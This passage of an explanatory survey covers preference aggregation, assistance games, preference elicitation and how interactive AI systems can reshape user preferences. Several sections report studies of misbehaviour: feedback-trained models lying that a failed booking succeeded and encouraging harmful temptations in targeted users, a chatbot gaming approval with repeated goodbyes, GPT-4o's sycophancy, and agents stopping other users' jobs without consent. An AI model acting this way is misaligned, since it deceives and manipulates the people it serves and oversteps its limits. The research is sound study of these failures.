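$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

leaving out logarithmic factors and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour. The first term shrinks as more annotators take part, but the second grows. To stop the second term from growing, a developer with ten times as many annotators needs 100 times as many comparisons from each one. The method also assumes that the developer can adjust each feature independently, and a model can hardly become briefer and more detailed at the same time.

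Ordinary pooled RLHF may be harder to manipulate than these results suggest. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled training has the same effect on everyone's welfare as picking a random annotator for each decision, which is strategyproof, if annotators always choose what they prefer and the model later faces the same mix of comparisons. Exaggeration doesn't help because the fit uses only people's choices, not a separate estimate of how much each person cares. But the proof applies to a model that reproduces the fitted probabilities, and further training often pushes a model towards its highest-scoring responses. Pooled training also has the same welfare losses as following a random annotator.

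Developers could instead train an aggregation rule to resist lies, by searching for profitable misreports during training and penalising the rule for them. An and Du describe this approach in automated auctions. They warn that the search can miss the most profitable lies, so a rule may look safe in training and then fail against someone who finds them.

Repeated interaction can also give people a reason to be honest, if the truth is known later. Hao and Duan consider a navigation app that trains a language model on its users' estimates of traffic. Suppose the app averages three estimates, and a user who thinks a road is 70% likely to be congested expects the other two users to report 40% each. An honest report gives an average of 50%, but reporting 100% raises it to 60%, closer to what the user believes. Hao and Duan mention a similar "wet bias" among weather forecasters, who may exaggerate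 the chance of rain to increase their influence on a platform's forecast.

In Hao and Duan's mechanism, the app later checks users' estimates against road sensor data and gives accurate users more weight in the next round, so a user who exaggerates risks losing influence. They prove that honest reporting is then each user's best strategy, and that the total extra loss compared with relying on the most accurate user grows only as √T over T rounds. The average extra loss per round therefore falls by a factor of ten between round 100 and round 10,000. The median doesn't improve in this way, because it never gives the best-informed user full weight.

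This incentive doesn't work in a one-time survey, because participants have no later influence to lose. But the mechanism works only when reports can be checked against a fact, and no sensor can measure which of two jokes is funnier or whether a model should be brief or warm.

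## How does a system learn what one user wants while serving that user?

Someone whose assistant works for nobody else has little to gain by misleading it. The assistant can still fail them, because people leave things out of their instructions and sometimes haven't decided what they want. An assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows, models the missing information. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it by these parts:

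- A set of states s, which are the situations the two can be in, with a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next.
- One set of actions for the person, a^H, and another for the machine, a^R.
- A preference θ, which the person knows. The machine knows only how likely each possible value is.
- A reward R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), which is the same for both.

Both try to maximise the expected total

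$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\right]$$

where γ is a number up to 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The formula contains no bonus for teaching or asking questions. Either is worthwhile only if it leads to better actions later.

The usual alternative is to learn a reward first and optimise it afterwards, as RLHF does with pooled judgments. In inverse reinforcement learning, for example, a machine watches a person do a task, works out which reward would explain their behaviour, and then pursues that reward alone. This assumes the person behaves as if the machine weren't there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such behaviour is not, in general, the best way to teach the machine.

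In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items first, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so the person slightly prefers paperclips. Working alone, they would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. If every θ was equally likely beforehand, the robot would then estimate θ at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot concludes that they like both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.04 on the items they make but gains 3.2 on the items the robot makes.

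Most of the benefit goes to people who are nearly indifferent. The best plan is to make one of each if θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554, and otherwise to make two of the preferred item. Averaged over all values of θ, this raises the total reward by only about 0.4%.

### When a question is worth asking

A system can also ask the user what they want. Suppose an assistant has to summarise a document and doesn't know whether the user wants a short or a long version. The right version is worth 10 to the user and the wrong one 4. The assistant estimates a 60% chance that the user wants the short one.

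Without asking, it should write the short version, with an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6. If it asks and gets a correct answer, the value is 10. The question is therefore worth 2.4, and if the interruption costs the user 1, the assistant should ask. If the assistant is already 90% sure, guessing is worth 9.4. The question then adds only 0.6, so the assistant should just write the short version. In general,

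$$\text{value of a question}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[R(a)\mid \text{answer}]\Big]-\max_a \mathbb{E}[R(a)]$$

A question is worth nothing if no answer would change what the assistant does. That can happen when people answer carelessly. If the user's answer is right only 80% of the time, the question is still worth 1.2 to the assistant that was 60% sure. But an assistant that was 90% sure the user wanted the short version would write it even if the user said "long", because that answer would probably be a mistake.

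*PACT* (2026) uses a similar calculation to train robots to decide when to ask. A robot earns 1 if it rightly stays silent and 1 − c if it asks a necessary question, where c is the cost of asking. It loses 1 if it wrongly stays silent and c if it asks an unnecessary question. If p is the chance that staying silent is right, silence earns 2p − 1 on average and asking earns 1 − p − c, so the robot should stay silent when

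$$p>\frac{2-c}{3}$$

Even when asking carries no penalty, this robot asks only if its chance of being wrong is above one in three. The assistant writing the summary would always ask a penalty-free question if the answer were reliable. They differ because *PACT*'s robot, when it asks an unnecessary question, loses the 1 point it would have earned by staying silent, as well as c. A developer who sets c to the true burden of an interruption will therefore get a robot that asks too rarely. The method also limits the number of questions per day.

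### A building assistant in Minecraft

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, far too few for most real tasks. AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant described earlier, faces more than 10^400. Only the person sees the blueprint of the house. The person and the assistant share a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Every correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and every incorrect one loses 1.

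Laidlaw and colleagues first tried a standard reinforcement learning method, which learned to build almost nothing. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so doing nothing looked safest. AssistanceZero instead separates predicting from acting. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses these estimates to compare possible actions.

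The assistant also needs a simulated person to practise with. Simulated people that pursued the goal almost perfectly built much faster than real people, while those that only imitated recorded players built too slowly. A combination of the two built at about human speed, and the researchers used it to compare several kinds of assistant.

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share of house built by the assistant |
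|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts what the person would build | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Same, then trained to imitate an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built the same house alone and with each of three assistants, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human.

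The comparison doesn't show that assistance games are better than RLHF. The researchers left out a full RLHF version because it is hard to judge a single action, such as a step to the left, in isolation. The imitating assistant learned from only nine recorded sessions with an expert assistant. The participants also knew exactly what they wanted because they had a blueprint to follow, which few people have when they ask for help with an essay or a holiday.

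### What theory can guarantee

AssistanceZero works well in tests but comes with no proof that it will find the best way to help. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives guarantees for a simpler game. In each of T rounds, the person has a wish that the assistant can't see. The person acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both learn the reward. The wish can change from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before the game starts.

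The benchmark is the best fixed pair of strategies in hindsight, one for the person and one for the assistant. Over T rounds, the researchers' algorithms earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of that pair's total reward, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the shortfall per round halves when the number of rounds rises 16-fold. If the person and the assistant agree beforehand on a code that links sequences of the person's actions to strategies for the assistant, the total shortfall grows only as about √T, and the shortfall per round halves when the number of rounds quadruples.

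Suppose the person has only two signals, such as two buttons. The assistant can then have at most two different responses ready, and it has to pick the pair that satisfies the most wishes. With many signals and responses, this becomes a covering problem, and no fast algorithm can guarantee more than 63% of the best possible result unless a widely held belief in computer science is false.

The guarantee disappears if wishes can depend on earlier rounds. Suppose there are three possible wishes and two buttons, and the assistant earns 1 point for guessing the wish. For each button, the assistant can guess at most one wish with a probability above 1/2, so it guesses at least one of the three wishes correctly no more than half the time. An opponent who knows the user's and the assistant's strategies can choose that wish in every round. One of the three wishes must come up in at most a third of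 the rounds, so a fixed code for the other two would have earned at least 2/3 of a point per round. The loss is therefore at least 1/6 of a point per round, or 100 points over 600 rounds, and the loss per round doesn't shrink with experience.

The proof rules out a guarantee that an assistant can cope with every case in which a user's wishes respond to its behaviour. It may still cope well with real users, who aren't trying to confuse it as much as possible. But even the positive result requires the user to follow a particular learning algorithm, which people who just want help are unlikely to do.

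### Learning by conversation

People can usually explain what they want in words as well as choose between two options, and a language model can ask about whatever they left out. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared such conversations with written instructions and labelled examples. The 388 participants spent up to five minutes describing their preferences about one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 then predicted their answers to new cases.

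In the conversations, GPT-4 asked open questions, yes-or-no questions or questions about examples it made up. Its score was the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. Conversations beat a written paragraph in six of ten comparisons of the final score, and in seven of ten when the score also took speed into account. Yes-or-no questions beat the written paragraph on every subject, though for the stolen bread the study was too small to rule out chance. For articles, the only subject with a ready-made pool of examples, open questions also clearly beat labelling examples from the pool.

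Participants generally found conversations no more mentally demanding than writing the paragraph, and often less, especially when the questions were yes-or-no or about examples. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". Greater effort might not have fixed this problem with written instructions. For email addresses, the written paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information at all.

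A language model may not choose its questions well. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) adds a separate statistical model that tracks what is still uncertain about the user. The statistical model chose more useful pairs of options to ask about than the language model alone, and it made better predictions from the same answers. When the language model made the predictions, open questions were far more useful than pairs. The statistical model couldn't use free-form answers, but it still predicted better from pairs than the language model did from open questions.

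*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) presents Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, a method that also tries to help people work out what they think. A user comments on a few varied examples of a machine's behaviour. A language model predicts which features matter to the user and suggests others they might consider. The user responds and can revise the earlier comments. The system then prompts the user for feedback on the example whose classification is most uncertain, and uses the whole conversation to evaluate new cases.

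The researchers tested this with 21 people who judged whether a character in a farming game behaved respectfully, and with nine others who judged self-driving car dilemmas. In the table, "comments only" means people explained their judgments of selected examples but didn't discuss them with the system. For the farming game, a score of 50% is no better than guessing.

| | Farming game | Car dilemmas |
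|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with reflective conversation | 68% | 65% |
| Accuracy with comments only | 59% | 53% |
| Accuracy of a small model trained on the person's own 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Accuracy of one model trained on everyone's labels (30 each) | 48% | 77% |
| Average length of the conversation | 16 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Average time to label 50 cases | 14 minutes | 12 minutes |

The conversations took much longer than labelling 30 cases, even though they covered only four examples in the farming game and six in the car dilemmas. At the participants' average pace, labelling 30 cases would take about eight minutes in the farming game and seven in the car dilemmas. Accuracy was nine percentage points higher with conversations in the farming game but 14 points lower in the car dilemmas, where they took more than twice as long as labelling.

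The farming game suited conversation because people meant different things by "respectful". One participant cared only about whether the character stayed in its own part of the orchard, while three others each used seven criteria. People agreed more about the cars, and a list of 26 numbers described each dilemma, so a small model could learn quickly from labels. The participants were small groups from one university, and the system used GPT-3.5, a far weaker model than current ones. A newer model might have needed less of people's time or judged the new cases better, so the size of the advantage in either direction could be quite different today.

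Some participants in the farming game changed their idea of respect when the system suggested features they hadn't considered. Standard assistance games assume fixed preferences, so they can't represent this change.

### Proposals that are hard to judge

Assistants often learn from what users accept and reject. A programmer might reject a complete rewrite of their code because it is bad, or because checking it would take all afternoon. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model both reasons. The user accepts a proposal with probability

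$$\sigma\big(\kappa\,[\,\Delta V-\rho\,g(d)\,]\big)$$

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry model, ΔV is how much the proposal would improve the work, and d is how far it departs from the current version. The function g turns that distance into a burden of checking, ρ is how much the burden weighs with this user, and κ is how consistently they respond.

Suppose a change of size d improves the work by d, g(d) = d², ρ = 0.5 and κ = 1. The assistant doesn't know ρ and estimates it from the user's responses. The last column gives the Fisher information, which measures how much one response helps to estimate ρ.

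| Size of change | Chance of acceptance | Expected immediate improvement | Information about ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.62 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 18% | 0.55 | 12.1 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.07 | 4.5 |

An assistant that wants its next proposal accepted should suggest a change of size 1. For the largest immediate improvement, it should choose size 2. But it learns most about ρ from a change of about size 3, which the user will probably reject. Smaller changes are so easy to check that the user's decision hardly depends on ρ, and the user rejects much larger ones almost regardless of ρ. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the proposal that reveals most about ρ is always one the user is more likely to reject than accept.

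One planner considers how each possible response would improve its next proposal. In simulations with no real users, it did better than planners that ignored the difficulty of checking or looked only one step ahead, at least when that difficulty was the main obstacle. Its reward depends only on the quality of the final result, so the reward doesn't fall when a user spends time checking a proposal that the planner expects them to reject. A developer would have to add a penalty for that time, much as *PACT* penalizes questions.

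### One machine for several people

Suppose each of the nine voters has an assistant that has learned its user's ranking perfectly. Three assistants would argue for A, three for B and three for C, but only one candidate can fill the post, so the result would still depend on the voting rule. Plurality would produce a three-way tie, which A wins alphabetically, and the Borda count would elect C. Better knowledge of each user makes the preference profile more accurate, but the system still needs a rule for choosing when users disagree.

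*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to N people with different preferences, served by one machine that tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. Choosing this goal means choosing how to settle conflicts between people, and it assumes that their rewards can be compared. It also gives people a reason to mislead the machine, because the impossibility theorems about voting apply to these games too.

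Researchers have studied a game in which people first act for themselves, showing a machine what they like, and the machine then acts for everyone. People have a reason to be honest because misleading the machine means choosing something worse for themselves in the first stage.

For example, Dana and Eli share a workshop with a robot. Each first makes some shelves for their own use, and then the robot makes shelves for both. Eli gets 2 more points from each of the robot's shelves if it is pine rather than walnut. Dana prefers walnut by either 1 or 3 points a shelf, but working walnut by hand takes 2 points of extra effort. If Dana's preference is 3 points, Dana will use walnut despite the extra effort, and the robot should use it too, since Dana's 3 points outweigh Eli's 2. If it is only 1 point, Dana will use pine, and so should the robot.

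With the weaker preference, Dana could still use walnut to fool the robot. Dana would lose 1 point on every shelf Dana makes and gain 1 on every shelf the robot makes. If Dana makes ten shelves and the robot makes five, Dana loses 5 points overall. If the robot makes fifty, Dana gains 40 points overall, while Eli loses 100.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, a second paper by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), shows that people reveal their preferences honestly through their work if they earn a large enough share of the rewards through their own actions. This condition gets harder to meet as machines improve, because when an assistant does nearly all the work, people earn little themselves and so have little to lose by misleading it.

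### An agent for each user

Giving each user a separate agent avoids having one machine balance everyone's interests, but the agents may then compete for the same things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that received every user's requests with separate agents that could usually message one another. The comparison used 77 simulated scenarios and up to five recent language models.

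The scenarios came from four settings. Researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Programmers' agents had to get changes into shared software before a deadline that not all of them could meet. Patients' agents sought urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, where helping one patient meant moving another. Personal assistants arranged group meals and trips.

The table shows results for teams whose agents could communicate. The first figure in each cell is for Claude Opus 5 and the second for Claude Sonnet 5.

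| Setting | Measure | One coordinator | An agent for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Shared software | Value of changes included, as a share of the best possible | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patients seen on time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |

In the fourth setting, one user in each group made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

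Some failures happened because no agent took charge. In the computing scenarios, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents acted in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents also interfered with other users' jobs, stopping or shrinking them without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did this about once every two runs, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so it probably doesn't explain the teams' poor results. Still, few users would want their jobs stopped without their consent.

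Communication often failed even when agents used it. In the group bookings, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the user's request, but it had read the request before ordering in only 47% to 67% of cases. In the clinic, agents that couldn't message one another did at least as well as those that could for four of the five models. The agents without messaging still had shared patient notes, which may have been enough.

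Paliskara and colleagues closed much of the gap. In the computing scenarios, they added a lead agent with no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value. Teams of four and eight then did better than the coordinator, but teams of sixteen did not. For the shared software, telling every agent the order of priority and dropping the last change raised the result to 97% for both models. Such teams have a rule for whose request comes first, which separate agents don't get merely by understanding their own users.

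In the clinic, the researchers told agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending a call. Success rose to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5. The coordinator's figures come from runs without these instructions, so the comparison doesn't prove that a team is better. In the group bookings, the researchers reran failed Opus 5 episodes. The agent honoured the request in 45.5% of unchanged reruns, and in 73.1% when the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages.

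The scenarios make coordination easier by ruling out exaggeration, because the researchers set each job's value according to what its user said about deadlines and consequences. Real users who knew that a coordinator ranked jobs by importance would have a reason to call every job urgent, so the coordinator would need some way to check their claims.

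## When does an interactive system change the preferences it asks about?

People often have only a vague preference before they are asked about it, but an assistant that learns from a user's answers usually assumes that the user already had one. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of psychological research suggesting that people form many of their preferences while answering, so that the wording and order of the questions affect the result.

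In a 1982 experiment, Barbara McNeil, Amos Tversky and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some participants read that of 100 patients, 90 live through surgery and 34 are alive after five years, while all 100 live through radiation and 22 are alive after five years. Others read the same outcomes stated as deaths. In the survival version, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% in the mortality version. The two descriptions are equivalent, so there is no reason to treat one percentage rather than the other as the real level of support.

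Answering a question can also change what people want. After choosing between two options, people tend to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Adaptive elicitation relies on early answers staying true, and some may stay true only because answering made the preference firmer.

A survey gives everyone the same wording, and that wording can decide a close contest. If it led voter 4 in the nine-voter example to swap A and C, A would beat C by 5 to 4, and the group would have a majority cycle instead of a Condorcet winner. But anyone can read the survey, and an organiser can test two wordings and compare the results. An interactive system can word the question differently for each person. If it earns a reward for certain answers, it can also learn which wording produces them, and no user sees what the others were told.

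Not every change is a problem. Someone who watched comedies in January may be watching thrillers by June because they tried a few and liked them, because a friend explained what makes them good, or because the streaming service pushed thrillers to keep people watching with cliffhangers. The viewing record looks the same in all three cases, but many people would object to the streaming service's push and few to the other two causes.

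### Users who are still finding out what they like

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who learns from experience. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options whose payoffs are unknown at first. In the assistive version, the person requests an option, a robot decides which one to provide, and the person experiences the result. The robot sees the requests but not how much the person enjoys the results.

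The robot can easily help a person who already knows what they like and requests the best option more often than any other. It can provide whatever they have requested most, and its expected total loss stays finite however long the process runs.

The same rule can fail badly when the person is still learning what they like. Suppose tea always gives a person half a point of enjoyment, while coffee gives a full point on 80% of mornings and nothing on the rest. Coffee is better on average, by 0.8 to 0.5. But if the first coffee is a bad one, the person's average for coffee is zero, so they go back to tea. A robot that follows the most common request will soon provide only tea, so the person never learns that coffee is better and loses an average of 0.3 points every morning.

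Chan and colleagues prove that the robot can avoid this by occasionally providing each option unprompted, less and less often over time. If the person most often requests whatever has worked best so far, the pair eventually choose the best option nearly all the time.

They also trained robots to help five kinds of simulated learner choose among four options over 50 rounds. The table shows how much the robots' help raised or lowered total reward.

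| How the person learns | Robot with the correct model of the learner | Robot that assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks what has worked best, sometimes picks at random | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out to be very good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
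| Plans almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

For four of the five learners, help that assumed they already knew their preferences was worse than no help. The largest gain came with the person who switches options after every failure. This is a poor way to choose alone, because one bad result is enough to make the person abandon the best option. But the robot can tell from each request exactly how the last round went, so it can plan almost as well as if it had observed the reward.

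Real people may not follow any of these five patterns, and a robot with the wrong model of how someone learns can also do harm. Helping well here sometimes means overriding a request, so a person who asks for tea and gets coffee may be better off on average but still be annoyed.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer from a learner's actions without intervening. They first assume only that the learner's average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find the best action by predicting that it is the learner's most recent action. When circumstances don't change, this loses at most one point more than the learner over the whole period. But the observer can't work out how strong the preference is. Someone who settles on thrillers might like them slightly or vastly more than comedies, and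 no method can always determine which.

Strength of preference becomes visible if people keep making mistakes in a regular way. Suppose the chance of choosing an option grows with its estimated value, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and the estimates gradually become correct. If N(a) is the number of times the person has chosen a, the observer can estimate

$$R(a)-R(b)\approx\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{N(a)}{N(b)}$$

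where β measures how reliably the person picks what they think is better. A split of 73 to 27 means a difference of 1 if β is 1, but only 0.2 if β is 5. An observer who doesn't know β therefore can't compare one person's intensity with another's.

In both studies, the person's underlying tastes never change. The person only finds out what they are.

### Reasons that change a person's mind

Some preferences rest on beliefs and can change when those beliefs improve. Kanwal and Tran mention their earlier research on students whose preferences about education rested on mistaken folk theories. Correcting the theories changed the preferences. The deliberative polls described earlier also aim for this kind of change, and users of a tutoring system or a therapy chatbot may want it too.

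A useful test of an argument is whether it would still persuade people after they heard what it left out. Systems that learn from approval don't apply this test. An accurate warning and an exaggerated one can both get a thumbs-up, and the exaggerated one may get it more often.

### When changing the user raises the score

Carroll and colleagues show how a system can gain by changing preferences even if nobody designed it to. Their model treats the user's preferences as part of the situation that the system's actions affect. The system chooses actions a₁, a₂ and so on to maximise

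$$\sum_t R_\theta(a_t)$$

where θ stands for the preferences that judge each action. If preferences can change, someone has to decide whether θ means the user's original preferences, the ones they hold at each moment, or the ones they end up with.

Suppose a news app shows Bob either ordinary news or conspiracy videos on each of two days. At first, Bob values a day of ordinary news at 4 and a day of conspiracy videos at 1. One day of the videos makes him believe the conspiracies, and he then values a day of ordinary news at 0 and a day of conspiracy videos at 10.

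| What the app shows on both days | Judged by Bob's original preferences | By his preferences at the start of each day | By his final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary news | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Conspiracy videos | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 10 = 11 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

An app judged by Bob's original preferences shows him the news. If it is judged in either of the other ways, it scores higher by converting him, and Bob will be pleased with the result.

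Common training methods implicitly favour some of a person's changing preferences over others. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems which maximise clicks over time are closest to using the preferences people have at each moment. Ordinary RLHF is closer to using final preferences, because annotators judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

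We can't tell from the numbers whether the change is good for Bob. If piano lessons replaced the conspiracy videos, the table could stay the same. Bob would dislike the first lesson and love the second, and most people would want the app to persist.

### Training on users' reactions

The argument shows that a system has an incentive, but the system still has to find a way to act on it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a system would learn to do so through ordinary training. They repeatedly trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, an assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to rate the assistant badly for admitting this, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to question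 whether the trip was a good idea.

In another setting, users talked to a therapy chatbot about harmful temptations, and only 2% of them rewarded it for encouraging the temptation. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged their temptations, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The standard tests for flattery and toxicity missed the problem, and a test on average users probably would too.

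The attempted fixes helped only partly. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, though it improved the models' scores on safety tests. The researchers also used a second language model to remove harmful-looking conversations from the training data. The booking assistant then stopped lying about the booking but talked users out of travelling instead.

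The users were language models, and the researchers wrote the prompts that made some of them easy to exploit, so the experiment can't show how often this would happen with real users. It does suggest one advantage of paid annotators, who usually judge responses to other people's requests. The model has no information about individual annotators, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

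*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a live trial at Meta. Users of its chatbot could add a heart to a response, and did so for about one response in a thousand. The researchers trained a model to predict hearts, then included its predictions in the chatbot's training alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. They tested the resulting versions on at least a million prompts each.

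| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Even the 28% increase only raised the rate from 1 heart per thousand responses to about 1.3. People often add a heart when they end a conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes over and over to a user who hadn't finished. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. A system that asks less learns less about what its user wants, and learning that is much of the purpose of interaction.

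A similar signal contributed to a public failure at OpenAI in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. "Sycophancy" is the usual term for an AI system's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

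The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The other test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' ratings and released it.

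An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. The Meta trial and OpenAI's account both show that a system can raise its approval without serving people better, but neither shows that users came to want different things.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, come closer to measuring an effect on users. They used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for signs that Claude might distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgment or make personal decisions for them. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average.

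Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and regretted it almost immediately, using phrases such as "it wasn't me". Users who had acted on false beliefs that Claude confirmed mostly kept believing them. The analysis covered single conversations, so it would have missed any regret that came later.

### Is users' approval the main cause of flattery?

If people simply prefer flattery, any method that learns from their judgments should produce it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for this preference in three collections of human judgments. They counted how often the preferred response agreed with the user more than its rival did, then subtracted how often it agreed less. The differences were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and they were often largest where agreement was justified, for example because the user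 was right.

The stage of training also matters. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on three measures of sycophancy after each stage. Before preference training, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy came from earlier stages, in which models learn from large amounts of text and from example answers.

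These results weaken the case against one-time preference collection more than the case against live feedback, because the three open models, unlike the Meta chatbot, didn't train on reactions from their own users.

Personal information can make a model more likely to agree when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models the same messages with and without a profile of the user. Placing a matching profile just before the message raised the rate of such agreement by about 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality also raised it, even when the conversation came from a different person. The information an assistant needs to serve its user well can therefore also make it less likely to correct them.

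Flattery also affects disputes between people. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which, in 48% of cases, 11 models supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. Two flatmates who each ask an assistant about the same quarrel could both be told they are right. If they then vote on a house rule, their votes will reflect firmer opinions than they held before asking.

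### Judging a system by earlier preferences

One remedy is to judge the system by what people wanted before it could influence them. A developer could collect preferences once, from people who haven't used the system, and keep those as the standard. In the two-day example, the app would then show Bob the news.

The standard fails if the original preferences were bad or uninformed. If the developer had first asked Bob when he already believed the conspiracies, the app would keep him a believer, even if he later began to doubt them. Asking him again from time to time might not help, because a believer would ask for more of the same. The coffee drinker's early preference for tea would also become permanent.

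A fixed standard, such as a person's original preferences, doesn't prevent influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man most wants to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there after he has come to dislike it.

A developer could instead use the preferences people would have developed without the system. This standard allows for people growing up and changing their minds. But someone has to estimate those preferences, and a tutor would get no credit for helping a student develop an interest they would never have found alone.

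### Asking again after reflection

People could also judge the system later, when they have had time to think. OpenAI promised something similar after the withdrawal, when it said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Delayed judgments would identify the messages that users regretted.

It wouldn't catch a change that the user has come to accept. Bob's final score of 20 is an endorsement, and the Claude users who kept their false beliefs might have given one too. Reflection is a better check if people can talk to someone else, see evidence that the system didn't select, and learn how the system tried to influence them. Even then, a developer has to decide how much reflection is enough and what to do if the person's earlier and later judgments still conflict.

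### Limiting optimisation

A developer can also give approval less weight. At the lower weight on hearts, Meta's chatbot lost only 4% in helpfulness, and the researchers didn't see it repeat its goodbyes. But "bye" still appeared almost three times as often as before.

Another limit is to make the system plan only a short way ahead. If the news app considered one day at a time, it would show Bob ordinary news, because 4 is more than 1. However, some harmful influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click today and reduces trust tomorrow, so a short-sighted system chooses it and one that looks further ahead might not. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the models learned to deceive even though the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges.

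Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which a system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the user could come to hold. This would rule out converting Bob, since his original self objects, and also the piano lessons, because the numbers are the same. When a person's possible selves disagree enough, the rule permits the system only to do nothing.

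### Constructive alignment

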